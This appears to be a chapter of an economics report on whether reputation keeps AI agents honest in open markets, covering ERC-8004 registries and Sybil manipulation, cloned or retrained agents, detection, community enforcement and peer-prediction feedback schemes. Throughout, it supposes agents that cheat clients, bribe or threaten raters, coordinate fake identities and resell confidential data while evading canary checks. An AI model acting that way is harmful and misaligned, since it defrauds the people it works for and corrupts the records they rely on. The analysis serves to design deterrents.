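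Darknet markets, where people trade illegal goods under pseudonyms, are closer to an open agent market because cheated buyers cannot go to court. *The Economic Functioning of Online Drugs Markets* (Bhaskar, Linacre and Machin, 2019) analysed more than 1.5 million sales and found that only a small proportion received bad ratings. Bad ratings reduced a seller's later sales and made the seller more likely to leave the market. So reputation can support a great deal of trade between pseudonymous traders.

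The same markets are known for exit scams, in which a trusted party collects as much money as it can and disappears. In March 2015 the operators of Evolution, then the leading market, shut the site and took the bitcoin that buyers had placed in escrow, which press reports valued at about $12 million. This fits Gatta and colleagues' account of why a good reputation can be dangerous, because operators hold more money as more people trust them. Bhaskar and colleagues found no sign that the scam deterred people from trading, as new platforms quickly replaced Evolution. This is evidence that users find these markets useful and that new operators can easily attract customers even after a previous operator has stolen from them.

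### What an ERC-8004 identity is tied to

The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), an Ethereum standard for agent registries, tied an agent's identity to a web domain and a blockchain address. In a later version of *ERC-8004*, the identity is a token that its holder can transfer. The token points to a file that describes the agent and where to reach it, and the holder can change this file. The identity registry doesn't tie the token to a legally accountable person or company, or prevent the holder from registering another identity.

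The reputation registry stores feedback from clients, and the validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. Under the later version, clients still needed an agent's authorisation to rate it, and scores had to be between 0 and 100. The contracts that went live in January 2026 don't require a rater to have dealt with the agent before, and they accept almost any number as a score. Their main restriction is that an agent's owner and authorised operators cannot rate it from their own addresses.

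Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They looked for Sybil behaviour, in which one party acts through many identities.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid file and a declared service (%) | 3 | 4 | 15 |
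| Reviewers flagged as coordinated Sybils (%) | 73.5 | 59.2 | 90.6 |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback once these are removed (%) | 15.8 | 77.9 | 86.8 |
| Median cost of manipulating a reputation ($) | 0.055 | 0.0042 | 0.0027 |

A single rating can also ruin an agent's average, because rating values have no practical limits. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that mean to 0. The standard warns against unfiltered averages, and buyers are supposed to count only ratings from reviewers they trust. But Xiong and colleagues found that the services meant to rate reviewers did not exist yet.

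On these figures, a cheat can get both a new name and a set of good reviews for a few cents. If buyers took the reviews at face value, newcomers would in effect have no dues to pay, and *k* would be close to zero. Buyers could restore the dues by counting only ratings that come with proof of a real payment, though a seller can also pay itself. The validation registry might work better, but Xiong and colleagues saw no confirmed deployment of it on the main networks.

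The data do not show that buyers have lost money by trusting these scores. Most registrations were placeholders, and an owner with many identities may not be planning to cheat. For example, the platform Nookplot's account registered 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

*AgentValve* (2026) notes that a reputation score alone doesn't cap how much a buyer entrusts to an agent, and instead limits what the buyer can lose. In the kind of trust network it describes, each agent decides how much to entrust to others, and fake identities cannot increase the total that honest agents entrust to the part of the network the cheat controls. If that total is 20, a cheat with a thousand names can still take no more than 20. This keeps the temptation to cheat small even if nobody knows who owns which name, but a newcomer whom nobody vouches for cannot get large orders.

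### When agents can be copied, retrained or sold

A human seller that abandons its name has to spend time building up a new one, but an owner that can copy its agent can prepare the replacement in advance. While the first copy earns its 4 per trade, a second can do its two jobs at cost under another name. If the second copy would otherwise have been idle, the spare name costs the owner nothing, and the first copy can cheat without interrupting the owner's income. Markets that expect copying would need dues that impose a real loss, such as unpaid work or a fee, rather than a period without profit.

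Copies that share a name are easier to discipline. If ten copies trade under one name and one cheats, all ten lose their later business, so the patience threshold falls from 0.6 to about 0.13. The advantage disappears if all ten cheat on the same day, because the gain is then also ten times as large. Copies of one program under one owner can coordinate such cheating much more easily than ten employees could.

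An owner who retrains an agent still has the same reputation to lose, but the agent's record is then evidence about the old model. In *ERC-8004*, a discussion thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum, one developer objected that an agent's registered signature does not cover the language model behind it. *The Shape-Shifting Agent* (Antoine, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an owner switches a code-auditing agent to a cheaper model. The agent's score stays at 800, and its client keeps trusting it until it misses a serious bug.

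A change of model matters most if the old agent was honest by disposition. Buyers that relied on that disposition lose their protection, while those that relied on the owner's fear of losing the name lose only some information about quality. Publishing a fingerprint of the current model would at least let buyers see when their evidence was out of date, though the fingerprint would also change with every harmless update.

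Letting sellers sell their names can keep a departing seller honest, as in Kreps's model, but it also lets a cheat return quickly by buying an established name. If newcomers must do two jobs without profit, an established name is worth 7.6 more than a new one at δ = 0.9. A cheat that buys a replacement at that price in the next period loses as much as one that does the two jobs itself, so honesty is still more profitable on a single order. But an agent could also buy a name to commit one large fraud. If it can collect prepayment for ten orders at once, it takes 100 with a name that cost 7.6.

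ERC-8004 makes some sales of agents' names visible, because the token's transfer is public and the registry clears the agent's payment address on transfer. Customers could then ignore a name's record from before the sale. But this would make names worthless to sell, so an owner about to leave the market would again have no resale value to protect. An owner could also sell the company or the password that controls the token without a visible transfer.

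### Evidence that would settle how far reputation binds

To measure how well reputation deters cheating, researchers would compare what an owner gains by cheating with what it loses while rebuilding its trade under a new name. Studies of accounts cannot measure that loss because they cannot track the owner after the account closes. A marketplace that privately verified its owners' identities could track them from one name to the next and report how many cheats return and how long they take to earn as much as before.

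Researchers could extend the postcard experiment to agents and estimate part of the loss without waiting for anyone to cheat. One honest owner would sell the same service under an old name, a new name, a name with one recorded offence, a name that had recently changed hands, and a name whose agent had openly switched models. The differences in price and number of orders would show how much buyers penalise each kind of seller.

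A marketplace could test whether sellers respond to that cost by randomly varying the price of a replacement identity among its existing sellers. If sellers stay honest because they fear losing their name, a higher price should reduce cheating mainly on orders where the gain from cheating used to exceed the cost of starting again but no longer does. If cheating were just as rare on orders where it was still profitable to cheat and start again, something other than reputation would be keeping those sellers honest.

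## Can later partners learn what an agent did?

A seller that can't change its name still loses nothing by cheating if later buyers never hear about it. Buyers usually hear about some cheating but not all of it, so observability is a matter of degree. Whether agents tell the truth about each other is a separate problem, so we assume for now that everything in a seller's record is true.

In the data-cleaning trade, a seller might return the file untouched and hope that nobody looks closely. Let *q* be the detection probability, and suppose that detection ends all of the seller's trade. Cheating then gains 6 now and, with probability *q*, costs the seller its continuation value of 4δ/(1 − δ). Honesty requires

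$$q \cdot \frac{4\delta}{1-\delta} \ge 6, \quad \text{which means} \quad \frac{\delta q}{1-\delta} \ge 1.5$$

If δ is only the chance of another trade, the seller can expect δ/(1 − δ) further trades. That number times *q* must be at least 1.5.

| Detection probability | Smallest δ that keeps the seller honest | Further trades expected at that δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 3 |
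| 0.1 | 0.94 | 15 |
| 0.01 | 0.993 | 150 |

Delayed news of cheating has a similar effect. If buyers always find out, but only after *d* trades, a seller that has cheated once has no reason to deliver in the meantime. It earns 10 in each of those trades and nothing afterwards, so honesty requires δ*ᵈ* to be at least 0.6. With a delay of ten trades, δ must be at least 0.95, about the same as when buyers find out immediately but detect only one in twelve or thirteen offences.

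### When honest work looks like cheating

Evidence can also make honest work look like cheating. A client may find errors in a cleaned data set that were caused by its own instructions. Let *f* be the chance that honest work looks like cheating, and take *f* = 0.1, *q* = 0.9 and δ = 0.9. If buyers never forgive, an honest seller loses its business after ten trades on average, even if it would otherwise have kept trading forever. At the start, its prospects are worth 21 instead of 40.

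Buyers can do better by limiting the punishment. In this example, suspending a seller for three trades is enough to deter cheating, and the honest seller's prospects are then worth 32. The complaint threshold that Yang and colleagues allowed their online merchants serves a similar purpose.

Some loss remains however well buyers choose the punishment. Like a deposit that honest sellers sometimes forfeit, the cost of a suspicious result must be at least 6/(*q* − *f*) to deter cheating. An honest seller bears this cost with probability *f*, which leaves it an average of at most

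$$4 - \frac{6f}{q-f}$$

per trade. This is 3.25 in the example. The formula doesn't contain δ, so even an extremely patient seller can't avoid the loss. If *q* is less than 2.5 times *f*, the result is negative and honest trade can't survive at all.

Who bears the loss depends on the kind of punishment. When a seller is suspended, it loses its profit and buyers lose the work. If the seller instead paid a fine of 7.5 after each suspicious result, it would still average 3.25, but trade would never stop and somebody else would receive the money. The seller would pay without a court forcing it to if refusing would end its trade, which is worth much more than 7.5.

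Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved a general version of this in 1994. Wolitzky (2022) explains in *Cooperation in Large Societies* that they extended Friedman's version of the folk theorem to noisy evidence. Players must be able to tell from the evidence, over time, that someone has broken the agreement and who did. If bad data could equally well be the client's fault or the seller's, they can't know whom to fine. Like Friedman's, the theorem assumes that the same players stay in the game.

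### Why a good reputation can fade

A few principled sellers can make selfish ones behave well, because the selfish ones want buyers to mistake them for principled ones. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, working paper 2003, journal version 2004) proves that this effect is temporary when the evidence of sellers' behavior is noisy.

They study a lasting player, here the seller, that meets a series of partners who each play once. The seller is either selfish or committed to a fixed way of acting, and its partners see only public signals of what it did. The theorem has three conditions:

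- Every signal can occur whatever the seller does, so no single result proves anything.
- Given enough signals, partners could work out any fixed way of acting from how often each signal occurs.
- Partners have a single best response to the committed type, and a selfish seller facing that response in a single game would rather act differently.

Then in every Nash equilibrium, if the seller is selfish, its partners' belief that it is committed falls to zero in the long run with probability 1.

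A very good reputation is hard to damage. Suppose buyers are 99 per cent sure that a seller is principled, and think that a selfish one would always cheat. After one suspicious result they are still 92 per cent sure, well above the two-thirds confidence they need before they will pay. A selfish seller can therefore cheat now and then and still be paid. But if it cheats in one trade out of five, 26 per cent of its results look suspicious, compared with 10 per cent for a seller that never cheats, and over several hundred trades buyers will notice the difference.

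Trade can continue after the seller's reputation has gone. Cripps and colleagues show that play approaches an equilibrium of the repeated game in which everyone knows the seller is selfish. Such an equilibrium can still include honest trade supported by punishment, but the seller loses the extra payoff it could expect while buyers were unsure whether it was selfish. In their example, a patient seller that might be committed can expect an average payoff close to 2 at the start. If everyone knows it is selfish, it can average at most 1.875 when a good signal follows honest play 90 per cent of the time and cheating 10 per cent of the time.

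The theorem doesn't cover perfect monitoring, where a single act of cheating can immediately expose a selfish seller, so the reputation can last forever. In the prepaid trade, the second condition holds only while buyers keep paying, because a seller without orders produces no evidence.

Cripps and colleagues conclude that lasting reputations need something that keeps renewing buyers' uncertainty, such as a seller whose type can change. Replacing an agent's model every few months may have this effect, because buyers then have a reason to keep watching and the new agent has a reason to show that it is reliable.

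### Strangers who know only their own experience

So far buyers have shared a record. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sometimes cooperate without one, even if each agent knows only what has happened to it. His mechanism is contagion. In the file swap, every agent keeps its agreements until someone cheats it, and then cheats everyone it meets. The cheating spreads from partner to partner and eventually gets back to the agent that started it.

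The number of cheats roughly doubles each round at first. In a market of 1,000 agents that meet at random, half are cheating after nine or ten rounds. An agent that starts the contagion and keeps cheating gains 1 per round while most of its partners are still honest, then loses up to 1 per round once most are cheating. By this approximation, it needs a δ of at least 0.93 to prefer honesty, compared with 0.5 if it always swapped with the same partner. The threshold rises only to about 0.97 in a market of a million, because contagion spreads so fast.

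However, an agent that has just been cheated may gain by keeping its agreements for a while to slow the contagion, if it is patient and thinks the contagion has only begun. Ellison (1994) solved this problem in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* by making the punishment milder. In one version, a public random signal occasionally prompts everyone to start cooperating again. The punishment is then just severe enough to deter an agent from starting a contagion, but not so severe that an agent would gain by resisting one that has already started.

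Ellison also found that this kind of cooperation survives small amounts of noise but, as Wolitzky points out, the result holds when errors become rare in a market of fixed size. If one swap in a thousand goes wrong by accident, a market of 10,000 agents has several accidents every round, and any of them could start a contagion. *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement* analyses a rule related to Ellison's, in which agents respond to an offence only with some probability, and finds that welfare falls as noise or the gain from cheating rises.

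A few agents that always cheat do even more damage. Wolitzky describes a theorem he proved with Takuo Sugaya, in which each agent has a small independent chance of being a committed cheat. In a large enough anonymous market, average payoffs are then close to what they would be if everyone cheated, no matter how patient the other agents are. For example, if each of 10,000 agents has a 1 per cent chance of being a committed cheat, the market will contain about 100 of them, give or take 10. If one more agent decides to cheat all the time, the market looks much as if it had 101 committed cheats instead of 100. That difference is well within the normal variation, so nobody's response can depend much on that agent's choice.

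For the same reason, a marketplace can't do much to deter cheating by publishing only its overall complaint rate. It needs information about individual agents, and the amount it needs grows with the number of agents.

On its own, recognising partners helps only if the same two agents meet often enough to punish each other directly. If they meet less often, Sugaya and Wolitzky's result still holds unless agents can also tell each other about the rest of the market. This gossip can restore cooperation when two agents can exchange everything they know before each trade.

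In the prepaid trade, a cheated buyer's threat to stop buying also isn't credible if it thinks most other sellers are still honest, because it would gain 5 by paying the next one. Joyee Deb and Julio González-Díaz showed in 2019 that a long opening phase can solve this problem, because a buyer cheated after that phase can believe that cooperation started breaking down long ago and that the breakdown has already spread. Independent owners would find it hard to coordinate on such a rule.

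### A central record

An alternative to contagion is to ask someone who keeps a record. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled this on the law merchant, the commercial code that private judges administered in medieval Europe. In their model no two traders ever meet twice, and a trader knows nothing about its partner's past unless it asks the judge. Each trade has six steps:

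1. Each trader can pay the judge to find out whether its partner has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two traders play a prisoner's dilemma, such as the file swap.
3. A trader can then appeal to the judge at its own expense, but only if it made the enquiry in step 1.
4. If the trader was honest and its partner cheated, the judge awards it damages.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. Nobody can force it to pay.
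6. The judge records any damages that remain unpaid.

An honest trader refuses to deal with anyone who has an unpaid judgment or who has not made the enquiry. (In the model it cheats them, which the three economists interpret as refusing to trade.) Each trader therefore has a selfish reason to do its part. It enquires because otherwise it could not trade safely or appeal. A cheated trader appeals because it expects to collect damages. The cheat pays them because an unpaid judgment would end its trade.

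In the file swap, each agent gains 1 from an honest exchange and can gain 1 more by cheating. Let *Q* be the price of an enquiry, *C* the cost of an appeal and *J* the damages, and assume that no money is lost when the cheat pays. The system works if

$$\frac{(1-Q)\,\delta}{1-\delta} \ge J \ge \max(1,\, C)$$

The damages must be high enough to deter cheating and to make an appeal worthwhile, but not so high that a cheat would rather leave the market than pay. With *Q* = 0.1 and *C* = 0.5, damages of 1 are enough and δ needs to be only about 0.53. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of agents in the market.

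The system also works under much worse conditions. In one of Milgrom and colleagues' examples, cheating brings in seven times as much as honest trade, an enquiry costs a third of the honest profit, an appeal costs three times that profit, and half of any payment is lost on the way. Traders still stay honest when δ is 0.9. They pay for enquiries in every trade, but if everyone follows the rules, nobody has to appeal.

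These results assume that the judge discovers the truth in every dispute and reports it honestly.

Historians have disputed the medieval evidence. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public institutions, rather than private judges, enforced contracts at the Champagne fairs, which inspired the model. The model still shows that a record can be enough to sustain honest trade, but the fairs are not good evidence that a record has done so without state enforcement.

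### Whether a record needs to include the partner's conduct

The judge's record is short because someone has already decided who was at fault. A record that lists what each agent did without assigning fault can make a justified response look like an offence.

If an agent's record in the file swap shows only how often it has cheated, cheating a known cheat adds the same mark as cheating an honest partner. An agent gains 1 by sending a worthless file to a known cheat, since it expects one in return, and it also gains 1 by cheating an honest partner (3 instead of 2). It therefore does best to cheat everyone if a mark reduces its later earnings by less than 1, and to keep its agreements with everyone, including known cheats, if a mark reduces them by more than 1. Neither kind of agent punishes cheats while cooperating with others, so a mark does not reduce later earnings after all.

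Selective punishment is possible if a mark costs exactly 1, because the agent is then indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Satoru Takahashi showed in 2010 that agents who can see their partner's whole history of actions, but nothing about that partner's earlier partners, can reach efficient cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In the file swap, such cooperation must depend on this indifference, so a small change in the payoffs would upset it.

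In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2018) tested such arrangements in theory by adding a few agents committed to a fixed behaviour. Each agent in their model sees a few of its partner's past actions. The committed agents destabilise the earlier mechanisms, including Takahashi's. Cooperation then fails if cheating gains more against a partner that keeps the agreement than against one that cheats. When cheating gains more against a cheater, Heller and Mohlin found a new combination of strategies that sustains cooperation.

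This comparison matters because it gives agents a reason to treat honest partners and cheats differently. If sending a genuine file to a cheat costs more than sending one to an honest partner, a mark can be expensive enough to protect honest partners and still cheap enough for agents to accept one when they punish a cheat. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, worked out how large the difference must be for a simple rule, under which two agents cooperate if each has fewer than *K* marks. Take the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual cheating as 1, and let *g* be the gain from cheating an honest partner and *l* the loss from being honest with a cheat. When agents stay for a long time and errors are rare, the rule can sustain cooperation if

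$$g < \frac{l}{1+l}$$

In the file swap, *g* and *l* are both 1, so the condition fails. If *g* were 0.5 and *l* were 2.5, the condition would hold, but at most 71 per cent of agents would cooperate at any time, because the others would have too many marks.

Choosing *K* is difficult. If one honest swap in a hundred produces a mark by mistake, an agent that makes 1,000 swaps will collect about ten marks without cheating. A low *K* would therefore exclude most agents that have made many swaps, but a high *K* would let an agent with a clean record cheat several times before it risked exclusion.

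A slightly richer record avoids most of this trouble. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021) prove in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* that recording what both sides did in each trade can support cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma, provided agents are long-lived and errors are rare. Later partners can ignore trades in which both agents cheated and penalise only agents who cheated an honest partner. The records don't need to include the partner's earlier history, or that of the partner's partners.

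Clark and colleagues also find that a record of an agent's own actions is enough when agents can punish a partner in a way they would not want to use on an honest one. In the prepaid trade, a buyer punishes a seller by refusing to pay, which would cost the buyer 5 if the seller was going to deliver. Later partners will not confuse this refusal with theft. A market for file swaps could get the same advantage by letting agents openly decline a swap and recording a refusal differently from a worthless file.

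### Which work leaves a checkable trace

The detection probability *q* depends heavily on the kind of work. A payment on a public blockchain leaves a complete record, so *q* is close to 1. For most other work, the record covers only part of what the client wanted.

| Work | What a later partner could check | What can remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Amount, time and recipient | Who owns the accounts |
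| Delivery of a file | That this exact file arrived by the deadline | Whether its contents are any good |
| Code with agreed tests | Whether the tests pass | Faults that the tests don't cover |
| Data cleaning | The quality of a random sample | Errors outside the sample |
| Advice or forecasts | How often they proved right | Whether a mistake was careless or unlucky |
| Keeping data confidential | Usually nothing | A copy sold to someone else |

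Clients can sometimes choose *q*. If 5 per cent of the rows in a data set contain errors and the seller has corrected none of them, a client that checks five random rows has a 23 per cent chance of finding an error. If it checks 45 rows, the chance is 90 per cent. This lowers the patience threshold from 0.87 to about 0.63, so checking 40 more rows can replace a great deal of expected future trade. A seller that corrects most of the errors but skips the difficult ones is much harder to catch.

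Advice is harder to judge because good work often fails. Suppose a careful adviser is wrong 40 per cent of the time and one that guesses is wrong 50 per cent of the time. Guessing then fails only 1.25 times as often as careful work, far short of the required ratio of 2.5. A marketplace could instead judge advisers on a hundred answers at once. A careful adviser would get fewer than 55 right about 13 per cent of the time, and one that guesses would do so about 82 per cent of the time. The marketplace must hide the score until all hundred answers are in, because an adviser that knew it was doing well could start guessing.

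Agreements not to do something, such as resell a client's data, leave the least evidence of whether an agent kept them. The client can create some evidence by giving each agent a copy of a mailing list that includes a different invented customer with a working address. A message to one of these addresses suggests which agent leaked the list. But this catches only leaks that lead to a message, and an agent that could recognise the invented customer would delete it before selling the list.

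## Will agents report truthfully about each other?

Most records of an agent's conduct come from its partners' reports, which we have so far assumed to be true. But a payoff-maximising agent tells the truth only if it gains by doing so, and once a trade is over it usually gains nothing. A market that relies on reputation therefore needs its agents to be honest both when they trade and when they describe the trade to others.

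### Why an agent would stay silent or lie

Reporting takes effort, and the benefit goes to other agents. *Reputation in Multi Agent Systems and the Incentives to Provide Feedback* (Heitz and König, 2009) describes published feedback as a public good, which everyone can use for free. The first agent to try an unknown seller also takes a risk that later buyers avoid by reading that agent's report.

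Competing agents have a reason to mislead as well as to keep quiet. *An Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanism* (Jurca and Faltings, 2003) points out that an agent that reports anything useful helps its competitors. A favorable report also increases demand for a seller whose time is limited, while a false complaint reduces that demand and makes the reporter look better by comparison.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) add in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* that raters may want to be nice or may fear retaliation. A software agent might not be built to be nice, but it has as much reason as a person to avoid a bad rating in return.

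A small bribe can be enough to stop a complaint. In the data-cleaning example, suppose a complaint would end the seller's future trade, which is worth 36 to it at δ = 0.9. A seller that has gained 6 by cheating offers the buyer 1 to keep quiet. The buyer has already lost its 10 and gets nothing for complaining, so it accepts, and the seller is still 5 better off than if it had delivered. A buyer can also threaten an honest seller with a false complaint, and the seller would pay up to 36 to prevent it.

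Unreported cheating and false complaints both weaken a seller's incentive to trade honestly. If buyers notice all cheating but report only half of it, the patience threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.75. If rivals also file false complaints about one honest delivery in ten, an honest seller keeps at most 2.5 of the 4 it earns per trade, however patient it is.

On the other hand, an agent with nothing at stake is indifferent between a true report and a false one, so even a slight dislike of lying would make it tell the truth. A seller's cost of lying must be at least 6 for it to deliver in a single trade, while a reporter's only has to outweigh the bribe. But a dislike of lying does not make an agent take the trouble to report.

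### Brokers that pay for matching reports

Jurca and Faltings proposed paying for reports through brokers, which are agents that buy and sell information about reputations. Each trade goes through four steps:

1. Each agent pays a broker for the most recent reports about its partner.
2. Both agents decide whether to trade.
3. After the trade, each agent can sell the same broker a report that its partner either cooperated or cheated. Only agents that bought information about a partner can sell a report about it.
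4. The broker waits for the next report about that partner and pays for the earlier one only if the two match.

The brokers set their prices to break even and use a separate currency, which agents cannot exchange for their trading profits. An agent that runs out of this currency can no longer use the service.

The broker never learns what happened. It compares each report with the next one because the reporter can't have seen that one yet. This rewards the truth only if an agent's conduct now is a good guide to its conduct next time. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Binary Reputation Mechanisms*, by Jurca and Faltings, gives the example of an online weather service that fails when its hardware or network breaks down. The service has a 95 per cent chance of working if it worked last time, and a 70 per cent chance of failing if it failed last time. A client that saw a failure therefore has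 a 70 per cent chance of payment if it reports the failure and a 30 per cent chance if it hides it.

In general, truthful reporting is a Nash equilibrium if the agent under review is more likely than not to repeat its last action. Jurca and Faltings also prove that no payment based on later reports can induce truthful reporting if an agent cooperates with a fixed probability that everyone knows. If a seller is known to deliver nine times out of ten, a buyer it has just cheated still expects the next buyer to report a delivery, so it earns more by reporting one too.

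Their argument for unknown sellers is weaker than it looks. An agent that cooperates with a fixed probability *p* repeats its last action with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never below one half. At *p* = 0.9 this is 0.82, but that figure is an average over cooperation and failure. After a failure, the chance of another failure is only 0.1. The argument holds while buyers don't know whether the seller is more likely to cooperate or fail, but reputation is meant to provide that information.

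Jurca and Faltings tested the scheme in a simulation with 5,000 trading agents and ten brokers, in which each agent played about 1,000 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. By using the brokers' information, agents avoided about 40 per cent of the interactions in which somebody would have cheated. One tenth of the agents always lied in their reports and another tenth lied half the time. Both groups eventually ran out of the brokers' currency and lost access to the service, as the theory predicts when fewer than half of all reports are false. Because the agents' conduct in trade followed set probabilities, the simulation could not show whether the reports would deter a seller from cheating.

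The damage liars do depends on how they lie. *Towards Incentive-Compatible Reputation Management*, an earlier paper by Jurca and Faltings, gives formulas for three kinds of lying. The table applies them to two sellers when 30 per cent of reporters always lie.

| What the liars report | Apparent delivery rate of a seller that delivers 90% of the time | Apparent delivery rate of a seller that delivers 30% of the time |
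|---|---|---|
| The opposite of what they saw | 66% | 42% |
| Always that the seller cheated | 63% | 21% |
| A random answer | 78% | 36% |

A buyer in the data-cleaning trade needs a two-thirds chance of delivery, so if it took the reports at face value, it would refuse the better seller in the first two cases. The better seller still ranks higher in all three cases. If more than half of reporters reported the opposite of what they saw, the ranking would reverse.

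The larger problem is that a payoff-maximising seller can build up an excellent record and then cheat occasionally. If buyers are paid for agreeing with later reports, a cheated buyer earns more by reporting good service, because it expects the next buyer to get good service. Jurca and Faltings conclude that every such payment scheme fails against some seller of this kind. These payments are better suited to persistent faults, such as poor skill or unreliable equipment, than to deliberate cheating.

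### Peer prediction

Miller and colleagues avoid part of this problem by asking about products of fixed quality. Their method, peer prediction, compares one buyer's report with another buyer's report on the same product.

Suppose that many buyers try a data-cleaning program that is equally likely to be good or bad, and that each perceives its quality correctly 80 per cent of the time. A buyer that saw good quality thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the program is good. The probability that another buyer also saw good quality is then

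$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

If a match pays 1 and the other buyer is truthful, a buyer earns 0.68 on average by reporting truthfully and 0.32 by lying, whether it saw good or bad quality.

Simple matching stops working when one answer is much more likely than the other. Suppose 90 per cent of such programs are good. A buyer that saw bad quality should still think the program is probably good, and that another buyer has a 62 per cent chance of seeing good quality. The first buyer would therefore earn more by reporting "good".

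Miller and colleagues therefore treat each report as a forecast. A buyer that reports "bad" implicitly forecasts a 62 per cent chance that the next report will be "good", while one that reports "good" forecasts 78 per cent. A central computer works out these forecasts and scores them against the next report with a proper scoring rule, under which an agent expects the highest score from its true forecast. One such rule is quadratic. If the forecast gives probability *g*ₖ to each possible report *k*, and report *n* then arrives, the score is

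$$2g_n - \sum_k g_k^2$$

The buyer that saw bad quality now expects 0.53 from telling the truth and 0.47 from lying. It doesn't have to calculate anything itself, but it must trust the computer to calculate correctly. The calculation requires knowing how common good programs are and how often buyers misjudge them.

The payments also have to cover the work of forming an opinion. In the case where good and bad programs are equally common, a buyer that reports "good" without trying the program still matches a truthful partner half the time. Trying it raises the chance from 0.5 to 0.68, so if a trial costs 0.9, a match must pay at least 5. Raters may otherwise skip the work, as Miller and colleagues illustrate with the news site Slashdot. Moderators there earned points for rating comments, and staff noticed that some ratings arrived faster than anyone could have read the comments.

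With at least three raters, the market can avoid a loss by charging each rater's payment to another rater whose own report does not affect the amount. But the raters then earn nothing on average, so somebody else has to pay for their effort. Another problem is that the last rater's report can't be checked against a later one. If that report is unreliable, the rater before has nothing reliable to match, and each earlier rater can in turn lose its reason to be honest, as happens before a known closing date. Miller and colleagues solve this problem by collecting the last three reports in secret and scoring them against each other in a ring.

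A more serious problem is that truthful reporting is not the only equilibrium. If every buyer always reports "good", every report matches and earns 1 instead of 0.68, and nobody has to try the program. A buyer that truthfully reported a bad program would earn nothing. The scoring rule does not remove this equilibrium. When 90 per cent of programs are good, truthful buyers score 0.63 on average, while buyers that all report "good" score 0.91. Raters therefore earn more in the equilibrium that gives later buyers no information.

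### Making empty agreement unprofitable

In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh found a way to change this for reports with two possible answers. Raters judge several products and receive a payment for agreeing about the same product, minus an amount based on how often they agree when judging different ones. The table shows the average payment when good and bad programs are equally common.

| What the raters do | Agreement on the same program | Agreement on different programs | Payment |
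|---|---|---|---|
| Report what they saw | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Always report "good" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always report the opposite of what they saw | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Agree in advance on a random answer for each program | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Always reporting "good" now earns nothing. Reporting the opposite of one's true opinion still pays as well as the truth, though raters would have little reason to coordinate on it. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extends the method to reports with more than two possible answers. Under its rule, no equilibrium pays more than truthful reporting, and raters that form no opinion earn strictly less.

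Later schemes aim for a stronger property. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) calls a scheme dominantly truthful if reporting truthfully maximises a rater's expected payment whatever the others do, and earns strictly more than an uninformative report when the others are truthful. Such schemes can pay each rater according to how much information its reports carry about its partner's reports. If all the other raters always report "good", their reports carry no information, so an honest rater earns no more than a lazy one.

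These schemes need raters to judge several similar products in the same way. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) acknowledges that this is a stronger assumption than single-task schemes make. The method in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) needs only one question, but raters must also predict how others will answer. It rewards answers that are more common than raters predicted. If raters expect 10 per cent of reports to be "bad" and 20 per cent are, "bad" earns a high score even though most raters disagree.

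The last row of the table is the hardest to deal with. Raters that can agree on their answers in advance earn almost three times as much as honest ones. The theorems exclude this by assuming that raters do not coordinate their answers on each product, but an owner with two identities can easily coordinate theirs.

The payments also have to outweigh bribes. In the simple matching case, a truthful report earns 0.36 more than a false one for each unit that a match pays. A match would have to pay more than 16.7 to outbid a seller willing to pay up to 6 to suppress a complaint, but the data-cleaning job itself is worth only 15 to the buyer. A market that can check some jobs itself would not need to rely on matching, but, as with a deposit, the penalty must be large if checks are rare. If the market checks 5 per cent of reports, a false one must cost the reporter 120 to outweigh a bribe of 6.

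### Buyers with a reputation for honest reports

An agent might also report truthfully because it wants others to believe its reports later. *Truthful Reputation Information in Electronic Markets without Independent Verification* (Jurca and Faltings, 2004) builds on this idea. The buyer and the seller each pay the market a fee before the trade, and the seller reports first afterwards. If the seller admits that it cheated, the market records this and returns both fees. If the seller claims to have delivered, the market asks the buyer. When the buyer agrees, the market records a good report for the seller and returns both fees. When the buyer disagrees, one of them must be lying, so the market records a bad report for the seller and returns neither fee.

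This would fail in a single trade, because a cheated buyer would confirm the seller's lie to get its fee back, and the seller would know that. A buyer that expects to return can do better by complaining. If the seller comes to believe that this buyer always reports the truth, it will expect a bad report every time it cheats the buyer, so it will start to deliver.

The buyer may have to lose a few fees first, but the number is limited. Suppose the seller initially thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the buyer always tells the truth, and is willing to cheat and deny it only while it thinks a truthful complaint is less likely than not. Each truthful complaint then at least doubles that 5 per cent, to at least 10, 20, 40 and then 80 per cent. A fifth doubling would exceed 100 per cent, so the seller cheats and denies it at most four times. In general, if the seller's initial belief is μ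 and it stops cheating once it thinks the probability of a truthful complaint is at least π, the limit is ln μ / ln π.

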